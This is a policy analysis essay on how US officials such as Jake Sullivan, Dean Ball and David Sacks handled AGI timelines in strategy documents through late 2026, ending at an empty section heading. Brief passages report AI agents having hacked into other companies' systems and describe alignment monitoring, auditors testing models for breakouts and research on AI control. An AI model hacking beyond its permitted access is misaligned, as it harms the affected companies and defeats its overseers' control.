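Sullivan was just as careful about this in a February interview with Walter Isaacson on CNN's *Amanpour* (2026). He described the first world as one in which "we are just a short time away from a true super intelligence". He said that many people, including the heads of major American laboratories, believe we live in that world, but he did not say that he believed it. On robotics, he said he could not settle whether today's language models would be enough or a different kind of model would be needed. He said the United States should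 "lay chips on both bets".

Yet Sullivan does make confident predictions about subjects he knows well. He told Isaacson that America and China are "absolutely going to have talks" on AI as serious as the Cold War nuclear talks. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that, at a Harvard forum in October 2026, he put the American lead over China at about six months. He also said that China wasn't ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", meaning limits on how fast the most advanced AI develops. The article reports no date for AGI.

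Some of Sullivan's recent writing gives near-term AGI less weight. Around the start of 2026 he published an article on AI risk, which Perfil carried in Spanish as *China y Estados Unidos deben tomarse en serio el riesgo*. He first discusses terrorists' use of AI, accidental military escalation and market crashes, and then a longer-term risk, that a powerful AI system could have goals its makers never intended. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) sets out a strategy for competing with China in AI, chips, biotechnology and clean energy. He writes that the contest "has no end date" and that the work will take "decades, not years", and he doesn't mention superintelligence.

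A strategy meant to last decades can be consistent with a distinct possibility of transformative AI in the next few years if its author treats slower progress as the base case. But Sullivan doesn't say that slower progress is his base case, and he doesn't test the strategy against faster progress, as he had urged the government to do four months earlier. He was writing under his own name and didn't need any agency to approve his opinions, so he could have included any date he liked for AGI. Government clearance therefore can't explain all of the silence about AGI in strategy documents.

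Sullivan still refuses to choose between the experts. A summary of the AI risk article in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* describes him as preparing the country for "every scenario across an uncertain spectrum", which is almost word for word what he said in October 2024.

### How to tell an assumption from an excuse

The planning assumption explains well why NSM-25 contains no date, but it would explain almost any document equally well. A vague strategy could be explained as drafters keeping their options open, and a strategy that deals only with present-day AI as drafters starting with the concrete problems. An official who never thought about AGI could adopt the explanation years later and sincerely believe it.

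Sullivan gave his explanation on the day NSM-25 came out, so he clearly didn't make it up later to defend the text. The explanation is good evidence of his own thinking, but weaker evidence of what the many other people who worked on the memorandum thought.

If near-term AGI was a planning assumption, the memorandum should include measures that people who expected AGI in 2060 wouldn't have bothered with. The check on whether frontier models could automate the development of other dangerous models may be one. But easier visas, secure chip supplies, more electricity and faster adoption by the armed forces would all have made sense to the experts at the slow end of Sullivan's spectrum.

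Sullivan and Feldman's own standard is even stricter. It requires a government that takes the possibility seriously to have a plan ready and a list of signs that it is time to use the plan. The Biden White House doesn't seem to have had such a plan for mass job losses, at least, since Buchanan described its talks with economists as an intellectual exercise. Employment policy wasn't mainly Sullivan's responsibility, but he did say that the government had to be ready for every scenario. He also thinks nobody can govern AI well without using it, but he admitted to Labenz that he used AI tools much less as national security adviser than he does now.

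The best evidence of whether near-term AGI shaped planning would be dated internal papers in which officials estimated its odds and compared options at those odds. If the estimates rose between 2023 and 2025 and the plans stayed the same, the assumption didn't affect the plans. Such papers may well exist. Sullivan told CNN that his staff had sent him regular memos about DeepSeek for well over a year before its breakthrough model surprised the world, and people who followed one Chinese company that closely could have done the same for AGI. NSM-25's classified annex is less likely to contain this evidence. A senior official said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) that it "primarily addresses adversary threats", so it could include some planning about AGI, but probably not much.

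On the public evidence, Sullivan held the assumption sincerely, but it influenced only minor parts of NSM-25. Even if everyone involved shared it, they may not have prepared enough. Sullivan acknowledged such a shortfall in the case of rare earth minerals, which China can withhold from American industry. He told Jordan Schneider, in the interview *Jake Sullivan*, that the administration had known about this weakness, talked about it openly and taken many credible steps, but that the country was still badly exposed. He said his administration had shown "not enough alacrity". He could judge this because anyone can see whether America still depends on Chinese rare earths. Nobody has proposed a comparable measure of readiness for AGI, so an official's claim to have planned for it is very hard to disprove.

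## Dean Ball and the drafting of America's AI Action Plan

The interviews with Buchanan and Sullivan are mostly about what they believed. Dean Ball has also described in some detail how he wrote a government document while holding beliefs that many of its readers didn't share.

Ball started Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, in January 2024. In the spring of 2025 he joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a small White House office with no budget power over other agencies. It had the job of writing the new AI plan that Trump had ordered in his first days back as president, so Ball became the plan's main drafter. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, and Ball left the following month.

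The plan has 30 objectives and more than 90 recommendations, on subjects from the electricity grid to deepfakes in court. Its introduction promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." But the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, or say when AI will reach any particular level of ability.

### Writing for a future reader

In June 2026, Ball told Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that in 2025 he already expected models with frightening cyber abilities by about the end of the year, but that Washington "wasn't living in that world". He therefore wrote for officials as they were in 2025 and as they would be slightly later, when they were "30% more AGI pilled", and then 50%. He hoped they would reread the plan then "in a totally different way".

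The percentages are a figure of speech. The method is to look for recommendations that a skeptic will accept today for ordinary reasons and that will matter more if he later changes his mind. For example, an official who thinks AGI is hype may still agree that the government should hire AI researchers to test models for cyber risks. If a new model alarms him two years later, the government will already have those researchers on staff.

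Ball was fairly critical of the finished plan. He admitted that people could see it as "five-dimensional chess", though he said he hadn't meant it that way. He thought it should have been more explicit that "we are really talking about generalist agents", meaning AI systems that can carry out many kinds of task on their own. He also wanted it to include more guidance for officials on what to do when AI becomes scary, including how not to panic.

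Ball gave two reasons why the plan says so little about AI governance, such as rules for the companies that build powerful models. One was a "tough Overton window" inside the administration, meaning that people could express only a narrow range of opinions without losing their audience. The other was that such rules should ideally come from Congress, while the plan covered only what the executive branch could do by itself. He introduced both with "my reasoning for it at the time would've been", so he was partly reconstructing his motives. He didn't say that the Overton window also kept the term AGI out of the plan, but it probably played some part, since some of his colleagues thought AI progress would peter out.

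### How the plan got through clearance

The executive orders that Trump signed alongside the plan went through the usual clearance process. The review of the plan itself was more flexible because, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* explains, the plan isn't formally binding and the orders are. Ball told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the plan contained no "shalls", which gave him a lot of freedom to design the review.

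1. **Holding the pen.** For most of the process Ball controlled the master text. When two agencies wanted incompatible wording, he decided between them.
2. **Drafting.** He had done most of the research before he joined the White House. He also read many of the 10,000 or so comments that the public sent in. By late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version.
3. **Rehearsing objections.** He asked AI models how, say, a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission would react to a general idea. He says that no AI wrote, edited or saw the plan itself.
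4. **Dividing the draft.** Each objective has a paragraph of explanation and a few bullet points. Ball sent these to the agencies named in them and to any others he thought had a stake. An agency that appeared in one bullet point received all of them for that objective, but not the rest of the plan. The Commerce Department appears so often that it saw nearly everything.
5. **Parallel reviews.** Ball and the agencies then negotiated over each piece for about two and a half months. He counts this as 20 or perhaps 40 separate reviews, which fits a plan with 30 objectives.
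6. **The whole text.** The other White House offices received the full plan about a month before publication and could comment on all of it. The agencies received it at the very last minute, and Ball asked them to approve only their own items.

The plan's introduction carries the names of Michael Kratsios, who was Ball's boss; David Sacks, the president's AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, but the president didn't sign the plan.

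Ball wanted to avoid leaks, delays and comments from career staff on subjects that weren't theirs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, recorded in August 2025, he said that if everyone in government had commented on everything, "a lot of cool ideas might have gotten squashed". He said officials sometimes leak a colleague's draft so that senior people will read about it in the newspaper, get angry and kill it.

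Even so, he found most of the agencies' comments useful. He compared his April draft to a blurry photograph that their feedback brought into focus. Agency staff know which laws permit an action and who is already doing something similar. Agency leaders are also more likely to carry out a recommendation they helped to word, and Ball visited many of them in person to win their support.

The main drawback is that few reviewers see how the pieces fit together. Under Ball's rule, a Labor Department official would have received the items on retraining workers, but not the one on the military's use of data centers in an emergency. She could approve her part without anyone asking whether the whole plan made sense if AI was about to do most cognitive work. Ball complained in 2026 that the plan reads like three dozen separate objectives with no common strategy. He said he would have fixed this with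 two more months, but reviewing the plan in pieces probably contributed to the problem.

Ball told Statecraft that agencies had sent him memos without any of the context and given him two hours to approve a policy. He called this the deep state at work. His own method also limited what reviewers could see, although he gave them much more time and explained his reasons.

The order of the steps suggests that if other people's opinions kept AGI out of the plan, they were most likely those of Ball's White House colleagues, or what he guessed those opinions to be. A sentence such as "AI may match human experts by 2029" would have belonged in the introduction, which was no single agency's responsibility. The agencies also saw the full text too late to change much, while the White House offices had a month. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball 2025), a podcast recorded on his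 last day in the job, Ball said that White House staff have to stay within the bounds the West Wing has agreed. He may therefore have left such a sentence out himself, without anyone having to delete it.

### The same words, read two ways

Ball's favorite example of hidden meaning is the plan's recommendation about emergencies, which he told Labenz "obliquely references" the military commandeering all the country's data centers and linking them in a national crisis. He compared the idea to the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays predict that the US government will eventually run an AGI project. Ball thought few people noticed the reference because he had described the idea in "sufficiently mundane language".

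The recommendation is certainly mundane. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, lists it fourth of five bullet points on AI in the Defense Department, just before one on military colleges. It recommends that the department make agreements with cloud companies and others to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The stated purpose is to be ready for "a significant conflict".

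Someone who doesn't expect AGI will see priority access to data centers as ordinary military logistics. The Pentagon already has agreements with airlines that let it use their planes in an emergency, and wars now need computers too. Someone who expects AGI will also see computing power as a supply of labor. If a data center could run 100,000 copies of a system that does an intelligence analyst's job, priority access to it would be like the power to call up 100,000 analysts overnight. An agreement covering most of the country's data centers would then be among the most important military arrangements in the world.

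Still, the text is milder than Ball's description of it. Commandeering means taking something whether or not the owner agrees, while the plan describes agreements made in advance. It also says "priority access" rather than exclusive control, and doesn't mention all the data centers or joining them together. A reader who became 50% more AGI-pilled would find the clause more important, but most of the Aschenbrenner idea would still be missing from it.

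A different part of the plan, on international diplomacy and security, warns that the strongest systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It adds that the risks in American frontier models are likely a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. The plan recommends that the Commerce Department's testing body evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers.

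A skeptic of AGI can read the passage as a list of familiar dangers that somewhat better chatbots could make worse. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive covered it similarly, as a warning about new kinds of cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction. A reader who expects AGI will notice that these dangers are only examples, leaving room for others, and will take the sentence about a preview as a hint that America's lead is short. Bullock, who works on AI law, praised the passage on the day it appeared for correctly identifying a possibility. His praise doesn't depend on AGI either, which shows how well the wording suits both kinds of reader.

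But the passage doesn't mention that humans could lose control of AI systems, the danger that many people who expect AGI worry about most. Biden's 2023 order had listed AI evading human control among its examples of serious risks. The Trump plan does recommend research on AI control, but on the grounds that the armed forces can't fully use systems whose behavior they can't predict.

Several other recommendations work in the same way:

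| What the plan recommends | If you expect AGI by 2029 | If you don't |
|---|---|---|
| Planning by the Labor Department for "a range of potential AI impact levels" | The range includes software replacing most office workers | The range covers somewhat more or fewer job losses than usual |
| Military and intelligence data centers that can resist the most capable foreign attackers | A rival that steals the model gets a huge workforce | Secret files need secure computers |
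| Research on how models work and how to control them | Humans must control systems more capable than themselves | Soldiers need tools that behave predictably |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | A warning that a rival is close to AGI | Normal monitoring of a competitor |

The plan's introduction forecasts that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Even for an AGI-pilled reader, that is hard to reconcile with agents that can do "all kinds of stuff". It also fits poorly with the plan's own proposals to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. A few weeks later Ball agreed with Labenz that self-driving cars come close to replacing drivers one for one, though he thought they might create new kinds of work. The sentence in the introduction looks like a political promise, and on at least this point the written and spoken versions conflict,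 rather than one just being vaguer.

### What it looks like to name AGI

One of the public comments gives an idea of what a more explicit plan might have contained. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted on March 14, defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses expert humans in arbitrary domains, and says progress toward it is rapidly accelerating. It cites forecasts that a weak form, able to replace much of the work people do at a computer, could emerge as early as 2026, and a forecast of 2030 for a strong form, which includes robots that can build a car from written instructions. The think tank adds that experts disagree widely about the risks and that policy should suit a wide range of scenarios.

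The think tank was friendly to the administration. It praised deregulation, wanted the cost-cutting operation DOGE to drive the government's adoption of AI, and complained about politically correct models. According to Labenz, Ball had been a fellow there before entering government, and he returned as a senior fellow afterwards. So four months before the plan came out, people close to Ball politically and professionally named AGI and gave dates for it in a comment to the government. The range of acceptable opinion was apparently narrower inside the White House than among its friends outside. But unlike the plan, the comment didn't need clearance from 20 agencies, and the president didn't have to defend it.

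Many of its practical proposals resemble those in the plan. Both propose faster environmental approval for data centers, automated laboratories, federal testing of foreign models, and a study of whether exported chips could report their location. None of these ideas depends on believing in AGI, so the drafters lost little by leaving out the term.

The plan kept less of the proposals that depend most on AGI. The foundation argued that "with AGI in sight" the government should monitor frontier AI in real time, from an operations center staffed around the clock. It wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to get up-to-date information from the companies. It also wanted to bring back a modified version of Biden's reporting duty. The plan instead offers evaluations done in partnership with developers and twice-yearly meetings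 on testing.

The foundation also warned that AI lawyers could flood the courts and that AI-written comments could overwhelm agencies. It wanted every agency to review its readiness for "a world with AGI". The plan tells agencies to give their staff access to AI tools, which is a much smaller request. Perhaps the White House would have rejected the foundation's ideas anyway, especially the one that revived part of a Biden order. But it is difficult even to argue for a round-the-clock AGI monitoring center in a document where the term "AGI" can't be used.

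### Testing Ball's account

Ball gave this account of writing for future readers eleven months after publication, when he was about to join OpenAI to lead a team on the future of AI policy. He had obvious reasons to remember the plan as far-sighted, and OpenAI benefits when people believe that AGI is near. However, Labenz says that OpenAI did not ask to review the episode and did not see it before it came out. Ball also volunteered several faults in his own work.

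The August 2025 interview with Labenz is a good check because Ball gave it within weeks of the plan's publication. He called AGI "so nebulous as a concept". He said true AGI would have to be as flexible as a human and learn from as few examples, and he didn't think anyone was especially close to that. He compared the human mind to a bird, which can land gracefully on a particular branch using very little energy. An airliner can't do that and needs fuel and a runway, but it is extremely useful. He said he had "high conviction" that companies would build a "Cognitive Boeing 737" between 2027 and 2030.

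Ball's expectation of very capable AI within a few years therefore predates 2026. Because he also drafted the plan, comparing it with his own statements is a cleaner test than comparing NSM-25 with Buchanan's interview. In August 2025 he named a type of system, a range of dates and a high level of confidence. The plan he had just finished names no such system, gives no date beyond "the near future" and uses the word "may". But he wasn't forecasting AGI as he defined it, and "AGI pilled" in the later interview is probably loose shorthand for taking the cognitive airliner seriously.

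Labenz also asked whether officials used explicit assumptions about timing, such as a 25% chance that mass unemployment would begin by 2027. Ball answered that everyone was sure of only one timeline, the end of Trump's term on January 20, 2029, and that it happened to match a lot of AI forecasts. When officials worked on electricity for data centers, their default was somewhere between 2028 and 2030. An administration that wants everything done before it leaves office will move about as fast as one that expects powerful AI by 2029, so drafters don't have to settle which of these is the reason for the pace.

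The August interviews are less supportive on why the plan sounds so ordinary. Ball told Labenz that officials should explain what AI can do for ordinary people and avoid talking "in abstract ways about the future". He said people stop listening when technologists talk about civilizations on other planets. One prominent figure in conservative circles had called the plan utopian just for saying that AI could read ancient scrolls, which it had already done. Frazier and colleagues got a similar answer in *Navigating AI Policy*, that the job was to find a path through "very complex political constraints" that several coalitions could support.

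These reasons are enough to explain the plain language. A drafter who wanted to keep a coalition together and sound practical would have written much the same plan with no future reader in mind. Ball may have been writing for that reader as well. If so, he had a good reason to keep quiet about it in August 2025, because telling officials that they would understand the plan once they knew more about AI is a poor way to get it implemented. But he may also have come to see the plan this way only after Washington grew more worried about AI. The emergency clause is the example where we can check his memory against the text, and his description of it is exaggerated, which makes hindsight a little more likely.

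Ball's record before he took office supports the general picture but not the details. Labenz recalls that around the start of 2024 Ball asked him about an apparent contradiction at OpenAI, which planned to rely on automated researchers to make AI safe while treating AI autonomy as a leading source of catastrophic risk. Soon after the 2024 election Ball published recommendations for the next administration, which Statecraft's interviewer remembers as a roadmap for how Trump's team could take AI safety seriously. Ball was clearly thinking about advanced AI well before he had a White House audience to consider, but we can't tell from this when he expected it to arrive.

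The most useful evidence would be notes that Ball wrote in February 2025, before he joined the government, while preparing ideas for its request for comments. He mentioned them in passing to Labenz that August, saying he had just looked at them and they were "pretty close" to the plan. If the notes discuss AGI or generalist agents, he removed those parts when he joined the White House or soon after. If they don't, the Overton window inside the administration can't be the main reason the plan omits these topics.

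Ball's method also depended on officials rereading the plan once they were more worried, and by his account this has only partly happened. He told The Cognitive Revolution that civil servants and more junior political staff were using the plan and had carried out perhaps 30 to 40% of it. He said the most senior officials, who mostly react to events, were reinventing some of its ideas, including outside evaluations of AI models and more technical expertise in government.

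## Trump administration officials and the term "super intelligence"

Ball wrote the Action Plan for a White House where some of his colleagues thought AI progress would peter out. Within weeks of its release in 2025, two of the president's AI advisers publicly dismissed the idea that AGI was close, a possibility the plan had left open. In 2026, Trump called all of AI "super intelligence," a term that had usually meant something well beyond AGI, and official documents used the term without forecasting anything. Neither episode fits the pattern of Buchanan, Sullivan and Ball, who each said more about powerful AI than their documents did.

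### The posts of August 2025

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI, and his name is on the plan's introduction. On August 9, 2025, 17 days after the plan came out, he posted on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints his argument. He wrote that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".

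Sacks saw the opposite happening. The leading models scored similarly on benchmarks, and companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which he thought shouldn't be possible if one of them had taken off. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, instead of one becoming all-knowing. He didn't deny that AI was improving, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

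The overtaking is reasonable evidence that the best model wasn't already making itself much better. If it had been, its lead should have grown from one release to the next, and Sacks was right that this wasn't happening. But the overtaking doesn't show when AGI will arrive. Sacks was pleased that five American companies were competing at the frontier, and all five could build AGI in 2028.

It was also too early to declare the doomers wrong, because *AI 2027* did not predict a runaway leader as early as August 2025. Sacks had grounds for the weaker claim that there was no sign of a take-off yet.

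Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and posted that the idea of AGI any time soon had been disproven. Events up to August 2025 could disprove only a forecast of AGI by then, and hardly anyone had made one. Slower progress than expected would have been a good reason to lower the odds for 2026 or 2027, but a much weaker reason to lower them for 2030. An official who read the post as planning advice could easily have concluded that AGI was decades away. Neither adviser said when he expected AGI.

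Their skepticism matched the mood in the industry. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was eager at the start of the year to say that AGI appeared imminent, but by August was calling the term unhelpful. Buchanan had said that the laboratories told Biden's White House to get ready for AGI. Trump's advisers may have picked up the opposite message from the laboratories.

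Sacks didn't contradict the plan, which carries his name and doesn't mention AGI or a take-off. But his post takes a side, so it is more definite than the plan, whose wording avoids taking one.

In the same month, Ball predicted his "Cognitive Boeing 737" by 2030. He and Sacks may have disagreed less than it seems, because several competing companies could each build such a system without any of them taking off in Sacks's sense.

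Sacks kept criticizing the doomers, but with a different argument. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which, Fortune (2025) reported, he meant a $1 billion plot by billionaires connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk seriously. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). Both claims are about people's attitudes to AI, so we can't tell from them whether he had changed his mind about when AGI will arrive.

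### How AI became "super intelligence"

Trump began promoting "super intelligence" as a new name for AI at the United Nations on September 22, 2026, when he complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, used the new name at the Security Council the next day. Croxton (2026) pointed out that week in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art. Trump signed the order telling agencies to use the new name on September 29.

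Trump's own explanations are mostly about how the words sound. At the White House that day he tried out "extreme", "superior" and "supreme" before deciding that "the word super is the best word of all", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. So he probably wasn't announcing that AI had passed a particular level of ability. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data center in their community.

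The order is harder to interpret than the president's remarks. In its opening section, Trump says that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that, as they improve, they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". If the term had its usual meaning, he would be claiming that AI far better than the best humans is already starting to arrive, which is bolder than anything Buchanan, Sullivan or Ball said.

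But the order still uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which agencies have to follow, so its opening section is better read as praise for the technology than as a forecast.

Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose legislative language for a new definition that reflects the capabilities in the opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. It is hard to see how anyone could test a model for these. The new definition could keep "super intelligence" as another name for AI or limit the term to the most capable systems. Arnold & Porter notes that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under existing laws.

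Only Congress could enact the new definition, and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress also passed one of the bills to ban artificial superintelligence, that ban could be in force while the government promoted "super intelligence" under the new definition.

The 60 days ended on November 28. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and it apparently hadn't done so by early December. In October, Trump had posted that the White House considers people who use the term "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". On November 28, he criticized a Fox News journalist for using it and wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for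 Use in US* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, doesn't mention an actual rule. The SEC regulates what public companies tell their investors, so such a rule might apply well beyond government.

On October 13 the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, but its founding memo would mean the same thing if "AI" replaced "SI". The memo, which appears in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), mentions the misuse of "SI" by foreign states, criminal organizations and people engaged in fraud. It also says that the new group will incorporate the work of the department's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which dates from January.

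In September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China's statement called an AI dialogue. The two governments could use different names because the American one doesn't commit anyone to a view about how capable AI will become.

### The accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is one page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The companies promise four layers of checks:

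1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
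4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord has "super intelligence" in its title, but its commitments are about frontier models. It says they should apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so they cover the best models of the day, however capable those are, and don't depend on a forecast. It also says that turning the commitments into law "over time" may make sense, but the published descriptions of the accord give no date or probability for any AI capability.

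The Action Plan's warning about the strongest AI systems left out the danger that humans could lose control of them. The accord goes further on this point by committing companies to monitor alignment and prevent unintended hacking. It followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The signatories were responding to something that had already happened, so they didn't need to believe that AGI was near, and the hacking controls would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

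Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. One company's auditor might try to provoke a model into breaking out of a test system, while another's might only read the company's records of past incidents. Both companies could then report that an independent auditor was satisfied, but the public couldn't compare the results.

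The companies have since promised to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from early December. The White House said it wants board oversight meetings to begin by January 31, 2027. These deadlines are for the companies' safety work and, like the 2027 target for data centers in Biden's infrastructure order, don't indicate when anyone expects a particular kind of AI.

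### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who ran the SEC during Trump's first term. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. The report is due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

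The public knows the Force's charter mainly through press reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter covers many subjects, from finance, energy and the water supply to biological threats, civil liberties and the possible harm from overregulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* quotes a line from Clayton's remit about responding to "SI-enabled threats", which again uses the new term as a synonym for AI.

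None of these reports specifies what level of AI ability the Force should prepare for, when such AI might arrive or how likely that is. The 120 days are a deadline for the report, though Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* says the work can continue for longer or pass to a government agency.

| | Which capability? | By when? | How likely? | What action follows? |
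|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, August 2025 | AI that improves itself into a "godlike superintelligence" | No date; no sign of it yet | Predictions were "wrong", but "this could change" | None named |
| Accord, September 2026 | "Frontier models", with no level of ability | None | No estimate | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Force's charter, October 2026 | AI in general | None for AI; 120 days for a report | No estimate | Study the risks and the government's role |
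| Trump, autumn 2026 | Technology "bigger than" the Industrial Revolution | None | No estimate | Stay ahead of China |

Of the four, Sacks described the most specific capability, but only to reject it. The accord describes the most specific action, but that action is voluntary. Some Democrats have criticized the Force on similar grounds. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would lead to concrete protections or was just public relations.

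At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), these are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Sacks is now the council's co-chair and an outside participant in the Force, so he will help lead a study of whether people can control their AI models, one of the main concerns of the doomers he dismissed in 2025. He may now take the problem more seriously, or he may expect the study to find that the fears were exaggerated.

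### What Trump, Clayton and Bessent say aloud

Trump is emphatic about how much AI will matter. In his post announcing the Force, he wrote that "many say" AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A few days earlier, he told reporters that it was "far bigger than the internet, not even close". Taken literally, he was describing transformative AI, and he hedged less than Sullivan did. But he attributed the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to other people, and he didn't say when AI would have such effects.

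Trump came closest to describing a decisive moment when he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. This would make sense if the first country to reach some level of ability gained a permanent lead, much like the take-off that Sacks called wrong. But Trump talks about many things as contests with one winner, so the remark is weak evidence that he expects a take-off. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that week that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, which would make China a close second.

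Trump sounds less worried about the dangers of AI in his remarks than in the accord he signed. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he has called warnings of AI doom a hoax and rejected new federal rules. Yet the accord describes its controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". These positions are just about compatible, because someone can think that AI won't destroy humanity and still want companies to stop their models from hacking. Even so, the accord includes alignment monitoring, which would surprise anyone who had heard only Trump's remarks.

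Bessent was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had all called within a month for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. He told Axios that "alarmism without solutions" wasn't leadership. When the interviewer asked about executives who want regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." His complaint is partly fair, since a company that thinks its own work is too dangerous can slow down without waiting for a law. But it would probably fall behind competitors that didn't, so its executives have an obvious reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Bessent recognizes the same problem between countries, since he said that America can't lose its lead to China.

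Bessent also takes some of the dangers more seriously than the word "alarmism" suggests. In September, according to Stan, he talked with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng about AI agents going rogue and about groups outside any government using AI to launch cyberattacks or spread disease. The administration planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Such a system would be useful with today's models, so the plan doesn't show that Bessent expects AGI soon.

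Clayton has said little about AI's future beyond wanting America to be first. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind increases "the identified, and unidentified, risks", particularly from adversaries. He expects the mechanisms for managing AI to come from dialogue with the industry. After the Force's first meeting, he said it had set out a way to ensure the companies implement the accord.

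Clayton's remark that Trump wanted to ensure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" shows how easily the new vocabulary can mislead. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* prints the term as one word without quotation marks. If the word had its usual meaning, Clayton would be saying that America already leads in machines far smarter than any human. He was almost certainly using the president's name for AI, but a reader who saw only the quotation could reasonably count him among the officials with very short timelines.

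Vice President JD Vance, a member of the Force, also spoke on September 29. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An official could make this statement about policy with any AGI timeline in mind. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

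Trump, Bessent, Clayton and Vance were all speaking in office, while Buchanan gave his forecast after he had left, so it would be unfair to conclude that Trump's officials have thought less about timing than Biden's did. Sullivan is a closer comparison because he was in office when he said that some experts expected dramatic progress "well within this decade", though he didn't say he agreed. The current officials might also give dates once they leave, but their use of "super intelligence" in 2026 won't help much in checking what they believed at the time.

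As of early December, the Force doesn't seem to have published its report. One of the report's subjects is standards for advanced models, which would require the Force to define which models count as advanced. It could use the amount of computing used in training, as Biden did in 2023, or it could name tasks a model must be able to do. If it names tasks, the administration will have to describe the level of AI it is preparing for, even if it gives no date.

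## The European Commission president and the British technology secretary

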